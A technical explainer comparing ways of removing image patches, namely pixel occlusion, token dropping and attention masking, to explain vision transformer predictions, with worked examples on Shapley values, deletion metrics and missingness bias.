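# Removing Image Regions to Explain Vision Transformers: Attention Masking Compared with Pixel Occlusion

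## How removing parts of an image explains a transformer's prediction

An image classifier takes a picture and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why a network made a prediction by reading those numbers. A common way to investigate is to remove part of the picture, run the classifier again and see how the probability changes.

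*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) starts from a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. Suppose a classifier gives the correct breed a probability of 0.90. To test whether that prediction depends on the owner, we remove the owner from the image and see how the probability changes. If it stays near 0.90, the owner mattered little. If it falls to 0.50, the prediction seems to depend partly on the owner, perhaps because many training photographs of that breed also show a person. We can also remove the snout or the paws to test which parts of the dog matter.

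Explaining predictions by removing parts of an image is older than vision transformers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across test images to test whether their network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the most probable label stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square hid the dog's face but not the ball, the label became "tennis ball".

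Covering a region with a grey square still gives the network pixel values to process. Every pixel must have some value, so anyone who removes a region has to choose what the network receives in its place. There are more options with vision transformers because of how they compute.

### From patches to a prediction

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. In its common form the network cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid, which makes 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix $E$ turns them into a vector, the patch's token, which in the "Base" model also has 768 entries. To each token the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks one place in the grid. A further token, the class token, starts from the same learned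 vector for every image. The input to the first layer is therefore a list of 197 vectors:

$$z_0 = [x_{\text{class}};\; x^1E;\; x^2E;\; \dots;\; x^{196}E] + E_{\text{pos}}$$

The Base model then applies 12 layers, each with two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN (layer normalisation) rescales the entries of each token. MSA (multi-head self-attention) lets tokens exchange information, and the MLP, a small two-layer network, processes each token separately. MSA and the MLP each add their output to the existing token. After the last layer, a classifier computes label probabilities from the class token alone.

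Translation models already used attention when Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built one around the version that the vision transformer adopts, scaled dot-product attention. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The score from token $i$ to token $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query with $j$'s key, divided by the square root of their length $D_h$. The softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

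$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{D_h})}$$

Token $i$ then receives the weighted sum of values $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$. With three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The division keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, a dot product over 64 of them has variance 64, and dividing it by 8 reduces the variance to 1. Each layer of the Base model runs 12 of these operations, called "heads", in parallel, each with vectors of length 64.

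Only a score of minus infinity gives an attention weight of exactly zero. Vaswani and colleagues used this to keep their translation model from attending to words it had not yet produced, and attention masking in images works the same way.

The MLP processes each token separately and the class token starts out identical for every image, so the class token gets all its information about a particular image through attention. Even so, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, caution against using attention weights to judge which patches matter, because attention is only one component in a long sequence of nonlinear operations. In addition, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lower layers already attend to much of the image, so a token in a later layer contains information from many patches besides its own.

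A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and needs a value at every grid position, so an experimenter can remove a region only by replacing its pixels with other values. A vision transformer processes a list of tokens that can have any length, so an experimenter can also delete a patch's token or block attention to it.

### Scores from partial images

An attribution gives each patch or pixel a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, the rates at which the output changes with tiny changes in the input. Others remove parts of the input and rerun the model. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) call these methods removal-based explanations. They describe 26 of them by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the results as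 scores. They trace the logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance.

$v(S)$ denotes the probability the model gives to the class in question when only the patches in the set $S$ are present, and $N$ denotes the full set of 196 patches. The methods below differ in which sets they try and how they combine the resulting values of $v$. Computing $v(S)$ requires removing the patches outside $S$, so any flaw in the removal operation affects all of the methods.

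Leave-one-out is the simplest way to score patches. The score of patch $i$ is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, the fall in probability when only that patch is removed. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives this formula for occlusion analysis, the procedure behind the grey square. An image of 196 patches takes 197 runs of the model. Leave-one-out can miss patches that carry redundant information. If either of two patches is enough for the network to recognise a dog, the probability might be 0.9 with one or both and 0.1 with neither. Removing just one of them changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

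LIME removes many regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are contiguous areas of similar pixels, and grey out random selections of them. They record the model's output for each altered image and fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which superpixels are present. The fit gives more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. Each superpixel's coefficient is its attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that methods of this kind cannot explain some behaviour. For example, the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

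RISE also uses random selections but fits no formula. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiply the image by random masks $M$ and define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\,]$$

Here $I$ is the image and $f$ is the model. Switching pixels off independently can cause large swings in confidence that have little to do with content. To guard against this side effect of removal, the method draws each mask on a coarse grid and enlarges it smoothly.

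Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made them a standard tool for explaining models under the name SHAP. With patches as players, the score of patch $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

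The bracket is the gain from adding patch $i$ to the patches in $S$. The fraction averages that gain over all sets, giving each set size equal total weight. In the example with two redundant patches, adding the first patch raises the output by 0.8 if the second is absent and by 0 if it is present, so the first patch scores 0.4. The second patch also scores 0.4. The scores sum to 0.8, the difference between the output for the full image and the output with every patch removed. Patches with equal contributions get equal scores, and a patch that never changes the output gets zero. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's linear fit returns exactly these values if its hand-picked weights are replaced with specific ones that count nearly empty images as heavily as nearly intact ones.

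There are $2^{196}$ sets of patches, about $10^{59}$, which is too many to run the model on, so in practice one runs it on only a sample. In their work on vision transformers, Covert and colleagues found that KernelSHAP, the usual sampling method, needs more than 100,000 runs of the model before a single explanation converges.

### Checking an attribution

Four methods can produce four different maps for the same image of a dog. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model's prediction depends on. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) ask researchers to distinguish faithfulness from other desirable qualities of an explanation, and to treat it as a matter of degree because it may be impossible for any method to meet a yes-or-no standard.

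Agreement with human judgement is a poor measure of whether an attribution map is faithful to the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relies on the road, a faithful map marks the road, but it will score badly when compared with a box drawn around the car. There are also no known correct attributions to check a map against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already had the correct attributions would not need a method to estimate them.

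Removing parts of an image can test whether a map correctly identifies the regions that matter to a prediction. If it does, removing those regions first should quickly weaken the prediction. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) developed this approach for colour images. Petsiuk and colleagues used it to create the two tests now in common use, deletion and insertion. Deletion starts with the intact image and removes pixels or patches from the most to the least important. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred image and restores them in the same order. Each test plots the model's confidence against the share of the image removed or restored and measures the area under the curve. A good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

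The numbers below are invented. They compare two maps of one image, with the same blank fill in both tests.

| Share removed or restored | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Deletion, map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Insertion, map A | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Insertion, map B | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

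The area is the average height of the curve when straight lines join the points. For map A's deletion curve, that is 0.25 × (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.01) = 0.29. Both maps' curves have the same end points, because the order of the regions doesn't affect the intact image or the blank one. The curves differ only on partial images, and map A does better on both tests.

Researchers still grade transformer explanations this way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, runs both tests on 196 patches. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) sets the 196 patches to zero one at a time, once starting from the most important and once from the least, and subtracts the area under the first run's curve from the area under the second's. The paper's BiCAM method scores about 0.38 (0.548 − 0.165) on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, compared with 0.27 for attention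 rollout, which combines attention weights across layers.

The area also depends on how a map distributes its values across the image. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) observes that deletion and insertion favour maps concentrated on the few pixels the model is most sensitive to. Its own explanations give one value to a whole part of the object, so they are at a disadvantage that may be unrelated to their faithfulness.

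### Lost evidence or an unfamiliar input

Return to the dog, whose probability fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when we covered the owner. The network lost whatever evidence the owner provided. It also received a picture with a grey silhouette in it, and probably no training photograph looked like that. Let $v^*(S)$ stand for the output the model would give if the removed patches were truly absent, with no side effect from the way we removed them. Then the drop has two parts:

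$$v(N) - v(S) = \underbrace{[v(N) - v^*(S)]}_{\text{lost evidence}} + \underbrace{[v^*(S) - v(S)]}_{\text{effect of the operation}}$$

If $v^*(S)$ is 0.85, the owner accounts for 0.05 of the drop and the silhouette for 0.35. If it is 0.55, the shares are reversed. We measure a drop of 0.40 in both cases, so we cannot distinguish them from that measurement alone.

Hooker and colleagues showed how large the second part can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet image with a constant, and the accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained the same architecture from scratch on images altered in this way, it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification had survived, so the 76-point fall does not measure lost evidence. The comparison is not exact, because the retrained network may use pixels that the first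 one ignored, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 63 points.

The same confusion can spoil a test of explanations. In a smaller experiment, Hooker and colleagues made artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. When they removed features in that order, the accuracy of a model already trained on the full data still dropped quickly, which would have made the ranking look fairly good. The concern predates that experiment, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) credits it to two papers from 2017.

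Removing or restoring part of an image can also add misleading evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may label an image a balloon if an oval region is restored to a plain canvas. They therefore started insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they kept a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

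Jain and colleagues call this kind of systematic error missingness bias, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) treats it as a risk whenever a model runs on partial inputs it was not designed for. Working on tokens does not automatically remove the risk. Covert and colleagues, who mask attention in vision transformers, warn that partial inputs still differ from the training data and that predictions on them may not behave as desired.

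### Making an explanation and grading one

Researchers remove image regions both to produce explanations and to evaluate them. LIME, RISE, leave-one-out and Shapley values use removal to produce explanations. The deletion and insertion metrics use it to evaluate explanations, including those produced without it, such as gradient-based maps. An error in $v(S)$ can distort the explanation in the first use and the evaluation in the second.

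When removal is used to produce an explanation, the error it introduces goes directly into the scores, but how much this affects them depends on the method. Leave-one-out removes only one of the 196 patches at a time. The Shapley formula gives half its total weight to comparisons that start from fewer than half of the patches, where the input is least like a photograph. An experiment on how sensibly a model behaves with many patches missing therefore matters much more for Shapley values than for leave-one-out.

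Grading is usually meant to rank explanation methods. The removal operation can change that ranking, since there is little reason to expect it to lower every method's curve by the same amount. One map may remove scattered patches while another removes a compact block, and the network may react differently to each pattern. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested a vision transformer with nine different fills and 6,000 explanations. The ranking under deletion depended so heavily on the fill that the paper calls the test unreliable. Rankings under insertion were somewhat more stable, though less so than on a convolutional network. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) had preferred deletion because it starts near the original image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary black one. That is true of the first few steps, but a full deletion curve also ends at the blank image.

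Using the same removal method to build and test an explanation can inflate its score. For example, a LIME map built and tested by greying out regions can score well because it tracks how the network reacts to grey.

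## What each way of removing a patch does inside the network

A vision transformer still turns a patch painted grey into a token with a position, and the other tokens can attend to it in every layer. Pixel occlusion therefore changes the token's content without removing the token. Operations on tokens or attention can cut off the token's influence, though some do so only partly.

### Writing over the pixels

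If the removed region lines up with the patch grid, the other tokens enter the first layer unchanged, because the network computes each token from its own 16 by 16 pixels. The fill can then affect those tokens only through attention. In a convolutional network, filters that overlap the region's border mix fill pixels with original pixels from the first layer on.

The simplest fill is a single colour, often made by setting the patch's values to zero. Standard preprocessing scales colour values to lie between 0 and 1, then normalises them by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For red, the usual ImageNet mean is 0.485 and the standard deviation is 0.229, so black becomes (0 − 0.485)/0.229 = −2.12, white becomes 2.25 and the mean red becomes 0. Zeros therefore make a black patch if the program writes them before normalisation, and a dull grey patch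 of the mean colour if it writes them afterwards. (Some vision transformers use 0.5 for both figures, which makes zero a mid-grey and black −1.) *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* compares "zero-valued (black)" patches with patches of the dataset's mean colour, which are different fills only if the zeros go in before normalisation.

"Black" can also be a more extreme value. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, worked with breast MRI scans normalised in a similar way and used −10 for black and 10 for white, both outside the range of intensities in their test scans. Their third fill, the minimum intensity of each scan, is within that range.

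Filling a patch with the mean colour sets its normalised pixel values to zero. Multiplying these by the patch-to-token matrix $E$ gives a vector of zeros, so the token holds little more than its position embedding (most implementations also add a constant). A black fill gives a different fixed vector. With either fill, all the filled patches have the same content and differ only in position.

The mean colour used to fill a patch can be taken from the whole image or from a single segment. *NAS-PO* (2026), a paper on training models that process both images and text, overwrites patches with the mean colour of the whole image, which preserves the image's overall colour and leaves the number and positions of the tokens unchanged. LIME usually fills each segment with its own mean colour. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, show how little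 this can remove. A classifier gave the label "Eskimo dog" a probability of 83% for a photograph of one, and still gave it 77% after they replaced every segment but one with its own mean colour. Neighbouring segments had slightly different means, so the outlines survived, and segments that were already nearly uniform hardly changed. The result also gets closer to the original picture as the segments get smaller.

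When black covered the same segments, the probability fell to 9%. Part of that fall may come from the black itself, so the result doesn't show that black is the better fill. Using a single colour hides the edges between removed segments, but the border with the remaining segments is still visible. The colour also has its own effect on the prediction if the classifier associates it with a particular label. Sokol and Flach point out that users of these methods usually assume there is no such association without checking.

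Random noise removes the patch's content without using a fixed colour. Jain and colleagues tried two versions, one with a single random colour per image and one with a random colour for each pixel. Per-pixel noise gives the patch a speckled texture that few photographs contain. Each draw also produces a different token, so $v(S)$ is random and a stable estimate needs several runs of the model.

Blurring a patch removes less information, because its token keeps the patch's average colour and some of its coarse layout. Jain and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels to entire images and could still roughly make out their labels. This matters for explanations because, as Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) note in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, a model may rely heavily on a region and still be insensitive to a partial disturbance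 of it, such as blur or added noise.

A generative model can fill the removed region with plausible content. The network then receives an ordinary-looking patch, with no unusual colour or edge to react to if the generator is good. But the most plausible content may be what was there before. For example, Balasubramanian and Feizi note that a generator may redraw a dog's snout after it is removed. Covert and colleagues tested an option that needs less computation, using random patches from other images in the dataset. These have natural colours and textures, but they can contain evidence for other labels.

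### Changing the token or the attention

An experimenter can also set the token itself to zero instead of changing the pixels, but the zero vector still takes part in the softmax. Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Vision Transformers with Dynamic Token Sparsification*, encountered this problem when they built a transformer that discards unhelpful tokens to save time. If the key is a vector of zeros, its dot product with any query is 0, and a score of 0 adds $e^0 = 1$ to the softmax's denominator. This reduces the attention weights on the other tokens, while the zero token contributes nothing to the output. (Bias terms in a real network shift the score somewhat.) A token zeroed only at the input attends to the other patches in the first layer, adds the result to itself, and passes that information back to them from the second layer on.

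A mask token is a vector reserved for missing patches. Language models such as BERT learn one while training to fill in hidden words. An ordinary image classifier is trained without one, so the token becomes useful only after further training. Covert and colleagues observe that fine-tuning a model on images with zeroed patches is equivalent to training it with a mask token, because the zeros always produce the same content vector. With either method, the network still receives a token with a position for each missing patch, so its input includes the locations of the gaps.

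Token dropping shortens the list of tokens that the network processes. In the version that Jain and colleagues implemented, the model first divides the whole image into patches, computes a token for each and adds the position embeddings. The program then deletes the tokens of the removed patches and passes the rest to the first layer. Because the embeddings are added before the deletion, a patch from the bottom right corner keeps the embedding for that corner even if its token is now fortieth in the list. If the program assigned positions after the deletion, many patches would get embeddings for the wrong locations.

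Attention masking keeps the full list but blocks access to part of it. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score from token $i$ to token $j$, and let $m_j$ be 1 if token $j$ stays and 0 if its patch is removed. The weights become

$$A_{ij} = \frac{m_j \exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k m_k \exp(s_{ik})}$$

To mask the removed tokens, the program subtracts a very large number from their attention scores before the softmax, so the exponentials of those scores round to zero. Covert and colleagues do this in every head of every layer. The explanation method AtMan only weakens the scores instead of blocking the tokens completely.

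A program can also set the attention weights on the removed tokens to zero after the softmax. Covert and colleagues tested this variant because vision transformer code often applies dropout, which randomly switches off connections during training, at the same point. The variant blocks the removed content as completely as masking before the softmax does, but the remaining weights no longer sum to one.

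### One patch in one softmax

In this example, an image has three patches, A, B and C. In one head of the first layer, the class token's attention scores are 0 for itself, 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 12.11, so A gets 7.39/12.11 = 0.61 of the attention. The table shows how the weights change when we remove A in different ways. We assume that blacking out A lowers its score from 2 to 1. That number is invented, and in a real network a black patch could attract more attention than the original.

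| Treatment of patch A | Class token | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Black fill (score falls to 1) | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Zeroed embedding (score is 0) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Masked before the softmax | 0.21 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Weight zeroed after the softmax | 0.08 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

(The rounded weights do not always add up exactly.)

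B has 2.72 times the weight of C in every row because none of the operations changes the tokens of B and C before the first layer, so their scores in that layer stay the same. The operations differ in how much attention still goes to A and what A contributes to the output. After a black fill, more than a third of what the class token receives is the value vector of a black square. After zeroing the embedding, a sixth of the attention goes to a token that contributes nothing. Masking before the softmax redistributes A's share among the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights.

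Zeroing A's weight afterwards gives the same mixture of B, C and the class token as masking does, multiplied by 0.39. The network adds this result to the class token, so the token moves in the same direction as under proper masking but only 39% as far, and later layers receive a token that contains too little of the image. The more attention the removed patches received, the weaker the update is.

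From the second layer on, the cases can't be compared as neatly, because the queries, keys and values of B and C also depend on how A was removed. By then, B and C have attended to A if nothing was removed, to the black square if A was occluded, or to neither if A was masked.

### Why dropping and masking give the same prediction

Token dropping and attention masking give the same class-token output in a standard vision transformer, which can be shown layer by layer. The kept tokens are identical in both versions of the network when they reach the first layer, because neither operation changes their content or position.

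Layer normalisation treats each token separately, so the kept tokens are still identical in the two networks after it. They therefore have the same queries, keys and values, and the same scores for one another. The removed tokens add zero to the softmax's denominator and to the weighted sum in the masked network, and are absent from both in the other network, so the kept tokens' attention outputs are the same. Each network then adds these outputs to the tokens and applies the MLP to each token separately, so the kept tokens leave the layer identical. The same is true of every later layer, so the final class tokens match apart from rounding errors.

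The masked tokens still attend to the kept tokens and change from layer to layer, but no kept token receives any information from them. Rao and colleagues also let each masked token attend to itself, which makes the computation more numerically stable and has no effect on the other tokens.

Programmers use the equivalence between dropping and masking tokens to process many partial images at once. Graphics processors need arrays of equal length, but partial images can have different numbers of tokens. Jain and colleagues pad the shorter lists with dummy tokens and mask those, so their token dropping relies on attention masking when the lists in a batch differ in length.

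### Where the equivalence breaks down

The argument relies on four facts: the classifier uses only the class token, tokens exchange information only through attention, attention runs over the full list of tokens, and masking starts in the first layer.

Some vision transformers average all the patch tokens after the last layer instead of using a class token. Token dropping still works in these models because only the kept tokens are averaged. Attention masking alone fails because the average still includes the masked tokens. Each masked token started from the pixels of its own patch, and each layer adds to a token without erasing it, so the removed content can reach the prediction directly. Covert and colleagues note that the average should then cover only the tokens one wishes to include.

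Removing tokens is harder in windowed transformers such as Swin, which computes attention inside small square windows and at several points merges each block of four neighbouring tokens into one. Merging mixes removed tokens with kept ones outside the attention step, where the mask has no effect. Dropping tokens leaves holes in the grid, which must be complete for both the windows and the merging. Masking also fails when the removed region covers a whole window. The mask then subtracts the same large number from every score, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so the removed tokens keep attending to one another. Convolutions between attention layers also let removed tokens affect kept ones, because a filter centred on a kept token covers its removed neighbours too. *Dynamic Spatial Sparsification for Efficient Vision Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) extends the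 token-discarding transformer's approach with separate versions for Swin and for convolutional networks.

The layer at which tokens are removed matters even in a plain transformer. Rao and colleagues' model has 12 layers and discards tokens before the 4th, 7th and 10th. By the first removal, every token has been through three rounds of attention, so the remaining tokens hold information from the patches about to be discarded. Keeping 70% of the tokens each time leaves about a third at the end (0.7³ = 0.34), but the ImageNet accuracy of DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, fell only from 79.8% to 79.3%. This is good evidence that the late layers can work with few tokens, but not that two thirds of the image was irrelevant, because the early layers had processed all of it. The model had also been trained for 30 epochs to adapt to the removal, and it selected which tokens to discard.

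To describe the effect of a patch, an explanation therefore has to block it starting at the first layer. Masking that starts in a later layer measures only how much the prediction still depends on that token after its content has spread to other tokens.

### What changes even under correct masking

Poolpol and colleagues describe attention masking as fully removing a patch from the model's computations. It does remove all of the patch's content, but it also leaves the network with one fewer token, so some regularities that held for every training image no longer hold.

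Attention masking changes the number of tokens the model processes. A standard Base model always processes 197 tokens during training, but a partial image may leave it with 50. Masking adds no artificial colours or edges, but it does affect the sums inside the attention layers. Suppose that a token spreads its attention evenly over $n$ patches whose values vary independently around zero. The average of those values then has a typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it is twice as large with 49 patches as with 196. Real attention is uneven and real patch values are not independent, so the factor of two is only an illustration, but it shows how a layer can produce outputs of an unfamiliar size from familiar patches.

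Masking also changes how the attention weights are distributed. In the small example, the class token's attention to itself rose from 0.08 to 0.21. If we remove every patch, the class token can attend only to itself, so that weight becomes 1 in all 12 layers, which never happens in training. Shapley values use the output for this empty image as their starting point, and that output comes from a state as far from normal operation as masking can produce.

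The third loss is whatever the token does for the rest of the network. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues examined tokens whose vectors are about ten times as long as the others. These made up about 2% of tokens in the large model they studied most closely. The long tokens appeared around the middle layers, mostly in plain background areas where a patch closely resembles its neighbours. A linear classifier could work out a patch's position from an ordinary token 41.7% of the time, but from a long token only 22.8% of the time. However, a classifier given a single long token could identify types of aircraft with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large, well-trained models reuse uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they trained models with a few extra blank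 tokens, which they call registers, the long patch tokens disappeared.

Removing a patch of plain sky may therefore also remove a place where the network stores information. If this lowers the prediction, the sky would get a high attribution for a reason that has little to do with its appearance. Removing a background patch can also have a large effect on attention. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) calls background patches "rogue tokens" when they draw more of the class token's attention in the last layer than any object patch does. Masking a rogue token in that layer frees a larger share of attention than masking any object patch.

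How much is lost probably depends on when the masking starts. If it starts in the first layer, another background patch may take over the masked patch's role. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gives some reason to expect this, because it traces the long tokens to a small set of neurons and shows that their function can move to an extra token without retraining. If masking starts after the middle layers, whatever the token has already stored becomes inaccessible. What the token stores is less settled. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) finds that long patch tokens relate more to structure and texture and that register tokens relate more to high-level concepts, so the two may not be interchangeable.

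Pixel occlusion leaves the token available for such a role. It may also create new candidates for that role, because the long tokens appear in uniform areas, and a block of identical grey patches is uniform. This is a conjecture based on how the long tokens behave in natural photographs, not a measured effect of grey fills.

### Cost, access and resolution

Dropping tokens saves computation. In the Base model, about 96% of the multiplications in a layer grow in proportion to the number of tokens, and the rest grow with its square. Dropping half the tokens before the first layer therefore cuts the computation roughly in half. Rao and colleagues dropped tokens later and gradually, and still reduced the arithmetic in DeiT-S by 37% and raised its speed from 1,338 to 2,062 images per second. Attention masking saves no computation, because the network still processes the removed tokens. The difference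 can be considerable for explanations that need many partial images, but only if one groups images with similar numbers of kept patches. Otherwise, processing the dummy tokens cancels the gain.

Filling pixels with a colour takes one ordinary run of the model for each partial image. Filling them with generated content also takes a run of the generator, which has to be trained first.

Pixel occlusion has the practical advantage that anyone who can submit an image to a classifier can use it, while token dropping and attention masking require the model's code and weights. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* describes adapting a vision transformer to accept attention masks as non-trivial. This adaptation is impossible if the model is available only through an online interface.

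Pixel occlusion is also more precise, since it can remove a single pixel or follow the outline of an ear. Operations on tokens remove whole patches, so they remove too much or too little when a region doesn't align with the patch grid. Jain and colleagues dropped every token that the region touches. A square of 14 by 14 pixels can overlap four patches, so the network can lose 1,024 pixels instead of 196. The excess is proportionally smaller for large superpixels, but it still makes comparisons with pixel occlusion slightly unequal, because the transformer loses more of the image.

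### Layer masking for convolutional networks

A convolutional network has no tokens to drop, but Balasubramanian and Feizi developed a way to imitate dropping them. Their method, layer masking, carries a map of the removed region through the network alongside the image and applies it at every layer.

Simply setting the removed region to zero at each layer would create a sudden step between the image and the zeros. Filters that respond to edges would react to this step, and the outline of the hole would appear as a bright line in the layer's output. Skipping every filter position that touches the hole would also fail, because the hole would grow from layer to layer until little of the image was left.

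Layer masking instead extends the surviving image a short way into the removed region before each convolution. It fills each removed cell next to the border with the average of its remaining neighbours, then fills the next row of cells the same way, until the filled strip is at least as wide as the filter. After the convolution, an output cell counts as present if the filter covered at least one cell that was present before the filling, and layer masking clears the others before the next layer. When the network averages over all positions near the end, layer masking rescales the average so that removed positions do not dilute it. Attention masking needs the same correction in a transformer with average pooling.

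In the version published in 2023, Balasubramanian and Feizi report that ResNet-50, without retraining, keeps an ImageNet accuracy above 70% with up to half of the image removed at random in patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They also plotted accuracy against the share of the image removed and measured the area under the curve, averaged over several ways of dividing the image and several orders of removal. The area was 0.56 for layer masking, 0.44 for a grey fill and 0.39 for a black one. The area for layer masking dropped to 0.45 when they padded with zeros instead of neighbouring values, so most of its gain over grey depends on avoiding artificial edges.

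Layer masking does not correspond exactly to attention masking. A masked transformer computes its prediction from the kept tokens alone, whereas a convolutional network with layer masking still processes artificial values along the border of every removed region, although these are smoother than a block of grey. Layer masking has finer resolution, however, since it works on single pixels.

Layer masking's advantage also depends on how the network was trained. Some training recipes cover parts of the images with grey to make the model more robust. When random patches were removed from the input to a ResNet-50 trained this way, a plain grey fill did better than layer masking, with an area of 0.72 compared with 0.61. The network's training had included grey patches but not the padded borders that layer masking produces.

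## What it means for a patch to be absent

When removing patches lowers the model's predicted probability, the drop can come from both lost evidence and a side effect of the removal operation. Separating the two requires $v^*(S)$, the output the model would give if the removed patches were truly absent. A classifier that has only processed whole images has no such output, so researchers have to define it. They use two definitions, which can disagree about whether a patch matters.

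### Independent fill and the conditional average

Let $x_S$ be the patches that remain, $\bar S$ the removed positions and $f$ the model's probability for the class in question. An independent fill keeps $x_S$ and puts unrelated content in the other positions. The content can be fixed, such as a grey square, or it can come from randomly chosen images $X'$, in which case we average the output over many draws:

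$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\big]$$

The conditional average instead runs over all the images that could have contained the remaining patches, weighted by how likely each of them is:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

If the owner is removed from the earlier photograph of the dog in its owner's arms, an independent fill might surround the dog with pieces of a road or a dinner plate. The conditional average covers plausible completions of the picture, most of which would include a person, because dogs are rarely at chest height unless someone is holding them.

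*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) calls the two versions off-manifold and on-manifold. The data manifold is the thin region that real examples occupy among all possible inputs. The catalogue of 26 removal-based methods by Covert and colleagues includes both versions. Occlusion and RISE use zeros, KernelSHAP draws replacement values independently, and PredDiff uses the conditional distribution. If the patches of an image were statistically independent, random draws would give the same result as the conditional average. But neighbouring patches usually show the same object or background, so for images the difference can be large.

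Whether missingness bias can exist also depends on the definition of absence. If absence means "replaced by grey", then $v(S)$ and $v^*(S)$ are equal for a grey fill, and the whole drop counts as lost evidence. Calling the effect of grey a bias requires another definition, and the main candidate is the conditional average.

### A patch that the model ignores

Suppose an image has two patches, each with a value of 1 or −1. 1 and −1 are equally common, so the mean is 0, and patch 2 always matches patch 1. The model outputs the value of patch 1. We want to explain its output of 1 when both patches are 1.

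| Patches present | Output with zero fill | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Patch 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Patch 2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when patch 2 is present alone. A zero fill then sets patch 1 to 0, so the output is 0. Under the conditional average, a 1 in patch 2 implies a 1 in patch 1, so the expected output is 1.

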